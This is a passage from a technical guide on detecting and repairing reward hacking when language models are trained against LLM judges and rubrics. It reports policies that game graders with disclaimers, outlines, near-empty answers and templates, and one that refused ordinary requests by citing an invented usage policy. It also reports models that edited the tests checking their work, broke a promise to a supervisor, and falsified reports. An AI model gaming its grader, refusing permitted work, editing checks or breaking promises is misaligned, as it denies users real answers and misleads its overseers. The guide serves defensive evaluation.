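Safety disclaimers gained more than any other kind of content in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. A generic disclaimer may be enough to avoid a penalty, as in a HealthBench question printed in *OPD Before RL* about neck pain from leaning over a phone. One criterion deducts 5 points from answers that don't advise seeking professional help if certain symptoms, such as tingling or numbness, appear or get worse. A warning that names those symptoms is useful, but a lenient judge may also accept "See a doctor if your symptoms get worse," which names none of them and fits every other medical prompt too.

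Sorting the prompts beforehand, as in the test for padding, also helps to tell boilerplate from caution. Here the prompts are sorted by whether an expert would add a warning. If disclaimers become more common only on prompts that call for one, the model may have learned when to warn people. If they become just as common on the other prompts, the model is probably adding them whether or not they are needed.

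Other stock content works the same way. Early in training, the patient-questioning model *Doctor-R1* (2025) repeated empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score but told the patient little. Its developers caught this by reading roughly 50 high-scoring conversations a day. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that added rare diseases to every case to raise the chance of a match, and a grader that favoured diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases.

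In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policy that fooled the reference judge had converged on a refusal. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it declined, cited an invented usage policy, and added a note approving its own refusal. The judge treated this as responsible behaviour. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

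### Outlines instead of answers

*OPD Before RL* also documents a template, from a second copying run, that describes an answer without giving one. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the model wrote bullet points telling the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance. The judge gave the response 30 out of 30 points, though it included neither.

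The rule flagged any answer with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, it flagged 42.6% of answers. When the same judge had to regrade answers and find evidence that the content was present, the mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362. If the regrading covered only the flagged answers, as in the paper's test of compliance claims, those answers lost an average of about 0.74, which is most of the credit an answer can get. The rule also flags legitimate advice, since a good answer to "How do I prepare for an interview?" may consist of instructions.

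The teacher in this run had no instruction to maximise the score, unlike the one behind the claims of compliance. The policy still gamed the score, but in a different way.

### Near-empty answers

The most extreme template responses have almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer against a reference. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic opener of the kind that normally comes before a solution, but the judge kept marking its answers correct. The policy also diverged abruptly from its starting model. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, so a check only for growing length would have missed the problem.

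They then gave ten contentless responses to a range of judges, on five sets of questions with reference answers:

| Judge | Accepted, on average | Accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts wasn't a reliable defence. It lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, worked much better in mathematics. On one set of school problems, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

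These judges are old, and newer ones vary in how easily they are fooled. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 such patterns on two 2026 models. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the most effective pattern on only 1.5% of maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one on 84.7% of problems, so a spot check with two or three patterns could easily have missed it.

Lyu and colleagues predict which hole a policy will find first from a quantity they call exposure:

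exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and passes 60% of the time receives about 1.5 rewards per step. One that appears in 4% and passes 30% of the time receives about 3.1, so it should win even though the judge accepts it less often. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. These results required planting the patterns in the model's earlier training data. The small policy had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and the runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

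Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries. Because most answers in a group failed on these problems, a single accepted trick was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly as it would have been on easy problems. It therefore makes sense to look for templates separately among the prompts the model handles worst.

### Measures for a whole set of answers

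*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that no metric applied to one output at a time can reveal this kind of collapse, because each output scores well on whatever the metric covers. Detecting it requires comparing outputs across the set.

The measures below need a few hundred prompts on unrelated subjects, with one answer per prompt from the starting model and one from each later checkpoint. The answers should be cut to equal length. Blanking out every word in an answer that also appears in its prompt helps too, because otherwise a template that inserts the user's topic will look original.

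The simplest measure is the overlap between two answers:

similarity(i, j) = |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ|

The similarity of two answers can be measured as the number of distinct five-word sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either answer. If two answers have 300 sequences each and share 60, their similarity is 60 / 540, or 11%. Answers on unrelated topics, such as blood thinners and landlords, should share almost none. Plotting the average similarity over all pairs against the training step shows whether answers are becoming more alike. This measure misses templates that keep the layout but change the words, so a program can also reduce each answer to a skeleton, such as "heading, paragraph, four bullets, bold conclusion", and count how many answers share the most common one.

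A second measure is the share of text in recurring phrases:

1. List the five-word sequences in every answer.
2. Keep those that occur in answers to at least 5% of the prompts.
3. Mark every word that belongs to a kept sequence.
4. Divide the marked words by all the words.

This one has the advantage of printing the template, so a person can read it.

Compression catches repetition that nobody thought to define. A file compressor stores repeated text once, so similar answers take less space together than apart:

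shared text = 1 − C(all answers joined) / (C(answer 1) + … + C(answer n))

If 200 answers take 240 kilobytes when compressed separately and 150 when joined and then compressed, the fraction saved by joining them is 1 − 150/240 = 0.375. Some saving is normal for any texts in one language, so only the rise since the start of training matters. The more familiar compression ratio, original size divided by compressed size, also rises when a single answer repeats itself, which is a different fault. Gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, so a large set needs a compressor with a longer window.

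### Entropy, and what it misses

Entropy measures how freely the policy chooses its next token:

h = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens w, and the result is averaged over positions. It is zero when the policy always makes the same choice. Over steps 300 to 600 of the science runs, Yang and colleagues measured 0.295 for ordinary training, 0.347 for the run with hidden criteria, and 0.356 for a variant that hid similar criteria together. The medicine runs had the same order, with a smaller gap. If the formula uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.295 is equivalent to an even choice among 1.34 tokens, and 0.347 to one among 1.41. This difference is modest, and the outputs themselves are stronger evidence of collapse.

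Entropy can also mislead in both directions. It falls when a model becomes confident for good reasons, and it can stay high while the model rewords one template endlessly. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call the second case template collapse and explain it with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

In template collapse, a model's responses barely depend on the prompt. The usual entropy curve doesn't show this because it tracks H(Z | X), the variety among texts Z written for the same prompt X, which can stay high even when responses to different prompts follow the same template. The mutual information, I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X), measures how much the text depends on the prompt, where H(Z) is the total variety of text across all prompts. It approaches zero in template collapse.

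They estimate this dependence by calculating how likely the policy was to write each text given each prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts for which the true prompt gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, random guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. A related score had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance across their experiments, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.14). A correlation of 0.39 is fairly weak, and they studied the reasoning of agents in multi-step tasks, not replies to users. A single topical word can also be enough to identify the prompt, so the likelihoods should be calculated without words copied from it.

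*RAGEN-2* also shows that templates can form without any gaming of the reward. When all the answers to a prompt get nearly the same reward, the policy learns little from the task. The penalty for drifting from the starting model and the bonus for varied output still apply in the same way to every prompt, so responses to different prompts become more alike. An evaluator therefore has to check that the grader rewards a template before calling it reward hacking.

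### The answer-swap test

The most direct check is to grade an answer against a prompt it wasn't written for. A template should keep most of its score, much as the hotel sentence scored well against any reference translation. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) shuffled questions among solutions to see whether a reward model relied on the question. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) score each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, several wrong prompts and three paraphrases. They report the drop under wrong prompts in standard deviations of the original scores, which is convenient for reward models because their scores have no fixed scale.

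With a rubric, the evaluator swaps the prompt and its rubric together. Here are invented averages for 200 answers from each of two checkpoints:

| Answers | Own prompt | Wrong prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Late in training | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The score rose by 0.28 on the right prompt and by 0.33 on the wrong one, so the late answers would have shown the whole improvement even if scored against the wrong prompt.

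The next step is to check which criteria the judge still marks as met after the swap. An answer about warfarin can be "well-organized" even under a prompt about mortgages, so credit for generic criteria may be correct, in which case the problem is that the rubric gives them too much weight. But if the judge marks 3% of prompt-specific criteria as met for early answers under the wrong prompt and 20% for late answers, it is giving false credit.

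Near-empty answers are the easiest templates to detect, since one fixed string sent to every prompt should never pass. Templates that mention the user's request are the hardest. Liu and colleagues' policy invented a rule against whatever each user had asked for, so its refusals might well score poorly when paired with a different prompt, and a swap test would then miss them. Blanking out the topic words in both the answer and the new prompt helps, though the judge may then lower the score because the text is hard to read.

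Evaluators can swap the reference answer instead of the prompt. In the study that found the vague diagnoses, researchers compared each diagnosis with related ones that were wrong for that patient. They gave no credit to a diagnosis that matched most of the wrong ones, because it was too vague.

### House style and fixed forms

Many developers want their model's answers to look alike, and some tasks require it. A lab report has set sections, and a program that reads JSON needs the same fields every time, so high similarity among such answers is a sign of competence. The evaluator should therefore compute similarity both within each type of task and between types. It is probably fine if recipes have come to resemble other recipes, but if a yes-or-no question now gets the same five sections as a recipe, the form no longer depends on the request.

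To distinguish a house style from a template that has replaced the answer, one can also delete the recurring phrases found earlier and give what remains to the reference judge. If the remainder still answers the question, the recurring phrases are only a matter of style. The template has replaced the answer if little remains or if the remainder would suit any prompt.

The grading prompt in *OPD Before RL* makes a similar distinction. It instructs the judge to penalise a plan that the answer never carries out, but not headings, summaries, completed step-by-step derivations, or an outline that the answer later fills in. By that standard, opening every reply with a two-line summary counts as a style, provided the content of the summary differs each time.

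## Proving that the feature causes the score

A feature can become more common as the score rises without causing the increase. Longer answers usually contain more headings, so if a grader rewards only length, headings will become more common too, and they will predict the score even among answers to the same prompt. A controlled edit that changes one feature while keeping the other fixed can separate their effects, which counting them can't do.

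To test whether a feature causes the score, the evaluator needs versions that differ only in that feature. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* uses pairs like this one, about leaving a phone on charge past 100%. One answer correctly says that nothing in particular happens, without a citation. The other says that phones die and cites a 2021 paper. If a judge picks the second answer, the citation may have swayed it, or it may be wrong about phones. Adding the correct answer with a citation and the wrong answer without one would show which.

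### Four versions of each answer

The full experiment is a two-by-two design. For each prompt, the evaluator prepares a correct answer and a wrong one that differs only in the decisive claim, such as whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. A program then adds the suspected feature to a copy of each, and the training grader scores all four. Here are invented average scores for 100 prompts, with headings as the feature:

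| | Without headings | With headings | Gain from headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Gain from being correct | 0.40 | 0.24 | |

Three numbers summarise the table. C and W are the scores of the correct and wrong answers, and the subscript is 1 if the answer has headings and 0 if it doesn't.

feature effect = ½ [(C₁ − C₀) + (W₁ − W₀)] = ½ (0.08 + 0.24) = 0.16

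content effect = ½ [(C₀ − W₀) + (C₁ − W₁)] = ½ (0.40 + 0.24) = 0.32

interaction = (C₁ − C₀) − (W₁ − W₀) = 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16

Headings cause part of the score, though correct content raises it twice as much. The negative interaction means headings help wrong answers more than correct ones, which makes structural mimicry effective. A positive interaction would be less worrying, because a grader might reasonably give credit for clear layout only when the content is correct. But a negative interaction can also come from a ceiling effect. If correct answers already score 0.97, headings can't add much to them. The evaluator should check how many answers are near the top of the scale before interpreting the difference.

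The feature effect also gives a rough estimate of how much of the score increase during training came from the feature. Suppose the share of answers with headings rose from 20% to 90% while the average score rose by 0.30. The extra headings would account for about 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.11 of that rise, a little over a third. The rest came from something else, perhaps real improvement or another feature. This estimate assumes that headings raise the score as much in the policy's own answers as in the edited ones. If most of the answers late in training are wrong, 0.24 is a better figure than 0.16.

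### Testing whether the effect is real

Because each prompt has all four versions, the evaluator can calculate a feature effect for every prompt and test whether the average differs from zero. Comparing versions of the same prompt removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. If the 100 effects in the example have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30 / √100 = 0.03. The average of 0.16 is then 5.3 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.22.

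The interaction is harder to measure than the feature effect. The feature effect is the average of two differences, and the interaction is the difference between them, so the interaction's standard deviation will be about twice as large if the two vary independently. With a standard deviation of 0.60, the interval for the interaction is −0.28 to −0.04. Measuring it as precisely as the feature effect would take four times as many prompts. Grading the same 100 prompts four times wouldn't be enough, because that only reduces the grader's noise.

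A permutation test avoids assumptions about the distribution of scores. The evaluator randomly flips the sign of each prompt's effect, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces an average as far from zero as the real one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses an exact version of this test on five judges, with the Holm correction for testing several at once. The smallest of the five p-values has to be below 0.05 / 5, the next below 0.05 / 4, and so on. Testing a checklist of ten features also requires such a correction.

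A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), when a judge nearly always repeats its own verdicts, even a handful of changed verdicts is significant, so significance alone would count almost every test as a bias. The paper therefore counts how many verdicts in 100 change beyond what chance would produce, and requires the excess to pass a margin. Across twelve tests, the median 2026 judge was biased on six with a margin of 2 verdicts in 100, but on only three with a margin of 10. It's best to choose the margin before the experiment, based on how much the score rose during the run. If the score rose by 0.30, an effect that could explain only 0.01 of that isn't what the evaluator is looking for.

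### A phrase that earns credit in any context

*Not X, but When* (2026) crosses a feature with its context, whereas the example above crossed it with correctness. The feature is the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which language models overuse. The construction is useful when somebody might believe X and adds nothing otherwise. The study gave judges answers containing it and edited versions that kept only the positive half ("Y") or reversed the order ("Y, not X").

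Each judge's preference for the original was about the same whether or not the context gave a reason for the correction. Without a reason, Claude Sonnet 5.5's preference for the original averaged 0.630 against the shortened version and 0.563 against the reordered one, where 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the original only slightly (0.519 and 0.517). When the correction served a purpose, neither judge's preference changed by more than 0.005, and all four 95% intervals for that difference included zero.

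The reordered version is the fairer comparison, because deleting "not X" also deletes some content. About half of Claude's preference remains in that comparison. Three reward models preferred the original order much more strongly, choosing it in 73% to 78% of the pairs where both versions had identical quality scores.

### How edits go wrong

All of this depends on the edit changing only one thing, and language models often change more. A model asked to add headings may also correct a mistake, add a missing fact or make the tone more confident. That was the main doubt about Su's reformatting test. *VoirDire* (2026) gives the same warning about a well-known set of GPT-4 rewrites, which add rich formatting or references to answers but can also rephrase or expand the text.

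Removing a feature seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, a judge rated simple rewrites out of 10 for how well they made the intended change. Rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.4, while those that removed one averaged 8.0. Guiding the rewriter with evidence raised the average for removals to 9.3.

Even a mechanical edit can have a confounder. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured judges' preference for markdown by putting a bullet in front of an otherwise identical answer, and found that the result depended on the answer's length. Results from testing headings on 40-word answers may therefore not hold for 500-word answers. The bulleted version also always came second, so a judge that favours one position would distort the result. Showing each pair in both orders fixes this.

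It is safest to make the edit with a program wherever the feature allows it, as in the earlier test that strips formatting. Changing length or vocabulary usually requires a language model, and its edits then need checking. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewrite unless enough of the original's words survive. The limits are stricter for maths and code, where a tiny change can make a right answer wrong, and every number must survive too. If no rewrite of an answer passes, the method draws no conclusion from that answer.

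Like BLEU, however, these checks can miss a lost "not", so a person should read a sample of the pairs. For each pair, the reader should check that the edited version makes the same claims and that nothing besides the feature has changed. It helps if the reader doesn't know the grader's scores. Even if the reader finds no faults in 50 pairs, the true fault rate could still be up to about 6%.

### Rewriting the rewrite

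Some unintended changes are so regular that it is easier to cancel them than to prevent them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, do this by rewriting each answer twice. The first rewrite removes the feature, and the second puts it back. The evaluator then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites, since both have been through the same editor:

effect = R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

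R is the grader's score. If an answer originally lacked the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the order of subtraction is reversed.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature with a known effect. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o made the rewrites, and it corrected typos without being asked. One review went like this:

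| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Over the whole dataset, the error of the single rewrite grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the error of the double rewrite stayed close to zero. The double rewrite also gave steady results in a second test, which measured whether length affects the score from a program that rates only how positive a text is. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

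Simply comparing long and short answers gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did on several leading reward models of 2024. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly a product of careless measurement. Other tests don't support so strong a conclusion. On some maths problems, for example, length alone decided an older reward model's choices. Still, the gap between the two methods is another reason to distrust correlations pooled across prompts. One of the reward models had been designed to correct several biases in another, including length bias. Measured by the double rewrite, it improved on length less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complex answers.

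The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same sorts of unintended change in both directions, and that those changes add to the score separately, without altering the feature's own effect. Either assumption can fail. The first fails if a model adds facts when lengthening an answer but doesn't remove facts when shortening one, because the added facts then count as part of the length effect. The second fails if the rewriter corrects the wrong answers in the headings example. Both rewrites would then be correct, and the comparison would show a gain of 0.08 instead of the 0.24 that headings add to wrong answers. Even after rewriting twice, it is still necessary to check that the wrong answers are still wrong.

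Reber and colleagues also report the effect separately for answers that had the feature and answers that lacked it, because the two effects can differ a lot. For a training run, it makes sense to measure both. Removing the feature from late answers shows how much of the current score depends on it, and adding it to early answers shows how much the policy could raise its score by using it.

### Stress tests for graders

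An evaluator can run the same kind of experiment before training to find out what a grader would reward. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that a rubric grader has already scored and changes them in three ways: it reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of the answer, or adds irrelevant text. A sound grader should lower the score for the first two changes and not raise it for the third. The reversed statements measure the content effect and the padding measures a feature effect, so a grader that reacts to none of these changes is insensitive rather than robust. The summed rubric reward that hardly changed when researchers deleted the key medical recommendation would fail this test.

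Newer judges don't do clearly better. In the twelve tests of *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The length results depend heavily on which answer is edited. The ordinary verbosity test changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 for each of the five 2026 judges. Making the better answer more verbose changed 10 to 19, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. The most likely reason is that the newer judges penalise padding, as several recent reward models do, and sometimes penalise it enough to reject the better answer.

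### Comparing graders with people

Even if headings raise the score, the grader may not be wrong, because readers may like headings too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had graders and people judge the same pairs of answers to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used the double-rewrite method to make pairs of answers, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

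They measure skew, the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. The graders preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On average across all the features, the graders disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

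The reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with them on about 41% of those pairs, so they were choosing flattery in the wrong pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at around 15%, and the reward models chose lists about as often as people did. This is only limited evidence of good judgement, because two judges who each independently pick the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or about 19%, of pairs.

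The reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where disagreement was above 50%. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

The training data, which all four reward models shared, may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had picked that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured, they had picked it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the reward models exaggerated these slight preferences. That is plausible for jargon, but the data favored structure more strongly, and the reward models matched people closely on structure, so an imbalance in the data can't fully explain the results.

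The pairs aren't perfect either. In a sample pair for length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one also specifies aerobic exercise such as jogging for at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions the hormone cortisol. A grader that prefers the longer answer may be rewarding the added detail. People saw the same pairs, so their disagreement with the grader is real, but some of it may be about the value of detail rather than length. Developers would therefore benefit from collecting human votes on some of the edited pairs. If headings raise the grader's score by 0.16 and people prefer the version with headings just as strongly, the grader needs much less repair.

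### Is the policy acting on beliefs about the grader?

Even when a feature causes the score, the policy may use it for either of two reasons. Training may have reinforced the feature as a habit, without the model representing a grader at all. Or the model may have learned to infer what its grader rewards and produce that. The two can produce identical answers during training. If the grader changes, a habit should persist for a while, whereas a model that infers what its grader rewards should switch to whatever it infers the new one rewards.

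Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call the second case reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. A post on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a model that had to generate a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

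Reasoning that explicit is useful evidence, but models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. So Højmark and colleagues change the model's belief by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader prefers. The documents never show a model following the preference, because the trained model could then just imitate that behaviour.

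Changing a single belief proved ambiguous. In early trials, models trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. A model that learns its grader likes some style might likewise infer that users do. The final method therefore sets the grader against somebody else and uses two copies of the model:

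1. Teach one copy that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the opposite.
2. Teach the other copy the reverse.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, where nobody mentions either preference.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate of using f from the first copy's.

The styles are harmless choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The difference between the rates is called the grader gap, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

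Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks it identified the right party every time, and the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. That may be right, as the training did move the gap in the expected direction, but it makes a single reading hard to interpret, so a change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence.

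### What the measurements found

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, regardless of the opposing party. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, these gaps should have grown too.

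They then tried something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

| Belief about what the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
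|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the copy that scored 87%. Most of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the other one, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. These honesty tests set the grader only against the leadership, so they lack the comparison that made the coding results convincing.

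Training a model to hack its rewards also widened the gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. Redwood had the impression that Kimi K2.5 absorbed its training less strongly than gpt-oss-120b, which fits the smaller rise.

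Someone diagnosing a run could adapt this method to headings by teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards headings and users prefer plain prose, teaching the other copy the reverse, and comparing how often each uses headings. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that tracking this gap through training could reveal when a model perceives that it is being rewarded for something its developers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues haven't yet shown that this works during a live run, and they tested coding style and honesty, not length, layout or keywords.

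The method also takes far more work than editing answers. Each copy trains on about 9,000 documents, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results were reliable. With a new model, a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores its grader or that training on the documents didn't work. The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run. An evaluator who only needs to know whether headings are inflating a score can skip this test, since the grader's flaw is the same whether the policy found it by chance or by searching for it.

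## Repairing the grader without moving the problem

If a controlled edit shows that headings raise the score, and human readers care about them much less, the grader needs changing. What to change depends on how it fails:

| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| The score rises with length when the claims stay the same | Correct the reward model for length, or add criteria that make padding costly |
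| Headings help wrong answers | Grade the extracted answer separately, or strip the layout before grading |
| The judge credits a topic, or a claim of compliance | Make the judge quote its evidence, and split criteria that have several parts |
| One template scores well on unrelated prompts | Give generic criteria less weight, or vary which criteria count |
| The judge marks every criterion correctly, but the answers got worse | Add the missing criteria |

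In the last case, paying for a better judge wastes money. Some other repairs are very small, such as Su's switch to a shorter judge prompt. The remedies below go further and change the reward itself.

### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Another, called ODIN, trains the reward model to produce separate outputs for length and quality. Both assume the bias grows linearly with length, but in practice it often levels off after about 100 tokens.

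Zhao and colleagues built a correction without that assumption, in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, complete with its length bias.
2. Train a small network that receives only an answer's length and predicts the reward model's score, so that it learns the shape of the bias.
3. Train the reward model further, with one term that rewards correct predictions of human preferences and another that penalises any correlation with the small network's output.

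In the third stage the two models take turns, eight steps each, so the small network can follow the bias as it changes. Zhao and colleagues compared all three corrections on the same preference data. These are the results with Gemma2-9B, where the win rate is for the best of eight answers against the starting model's ordinary ones:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
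|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 158 |
| Two outputs (ODIN) | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

The fitted curve reduced the gap between the first two columns from 33 points to 3. Each test pair contains two answers to the same prompt, so the improvement holds within prompts and not only in a pooled correlation. The fixed penalty did very little, though a larger one would presumably have done more. The fitted curve also came first with Qwen2.5-7B, but beat ODIN by only about one point.

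All three methods push towards a reward that ignores length, which overcorrects if longer answers really are somewhat better. Zhao and colleagues also ran general benchmarks, where the fitted curve did slightly better than the others, but they didn't check whether the answers had become more confident or more heavily formatted.

### Closing holes in a rubric

Some rubrics explicitly require surface features. Yang and colleagues give an example from their medical training data, a rubric for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury. It requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. A model that stuffs these keywords into its answer is meeting the rubric's criteria as written, so the remedy is to delete those criteria.

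Negative criteria, such as the one against self-evaluation in *AdvancedIF*, cover only faults that the developers have already seen. The penalty can also be too small. Suppose a sentence of self-praise leads the judge to credit two criteria, worth 0.7 each, that the answer doesn't meet. With a negative criterion worth 1.0, the policy would still gain 0.4 by including the sentence. Negative criteria also take time to write, as Yang and colleagues point out.

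Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the holes before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, uses language models to attack and repair each rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A verifier grades it. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
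4. A repair agent rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The verifier grades the bad answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a review agent finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. A bad answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia would pass, so the repaired rubric also checks where the answer places the city.

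To measure the quality of the rubrics, the researchers took pairs of answers with a known winner and counted how often each rubric gave the winner a higher score. Across nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote in one go averaged 70.1% accuracy, the repaired ones 77.1%, and the best competing method 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual answer, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the test sets it was lower than with no repair, perhaps because some of the new criteria penalized good answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (an average of 4.66 criteria against 4.36 on one benchmark), so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

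Training on the repaired rubrics also gave better results. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competitor. With the 7-billion-parameter version, that competitor had a slightly higher raw win rate (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after the length correction (31.9% against 33.6%). *Rubric Armor* calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems fair. The paper doesn't plot a training grader's score alongside a reference judge's during a run, so it is unclear whether the repaired rubrics delayed the point where the two scores diverge.

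The attacks probably miss some exploits that a policy would find, because a policy gets many thousands of tries and the attacker gets seven per rubric. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, also filled every role except the verifier, so the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer will all miss any defect that this model can't recognise.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

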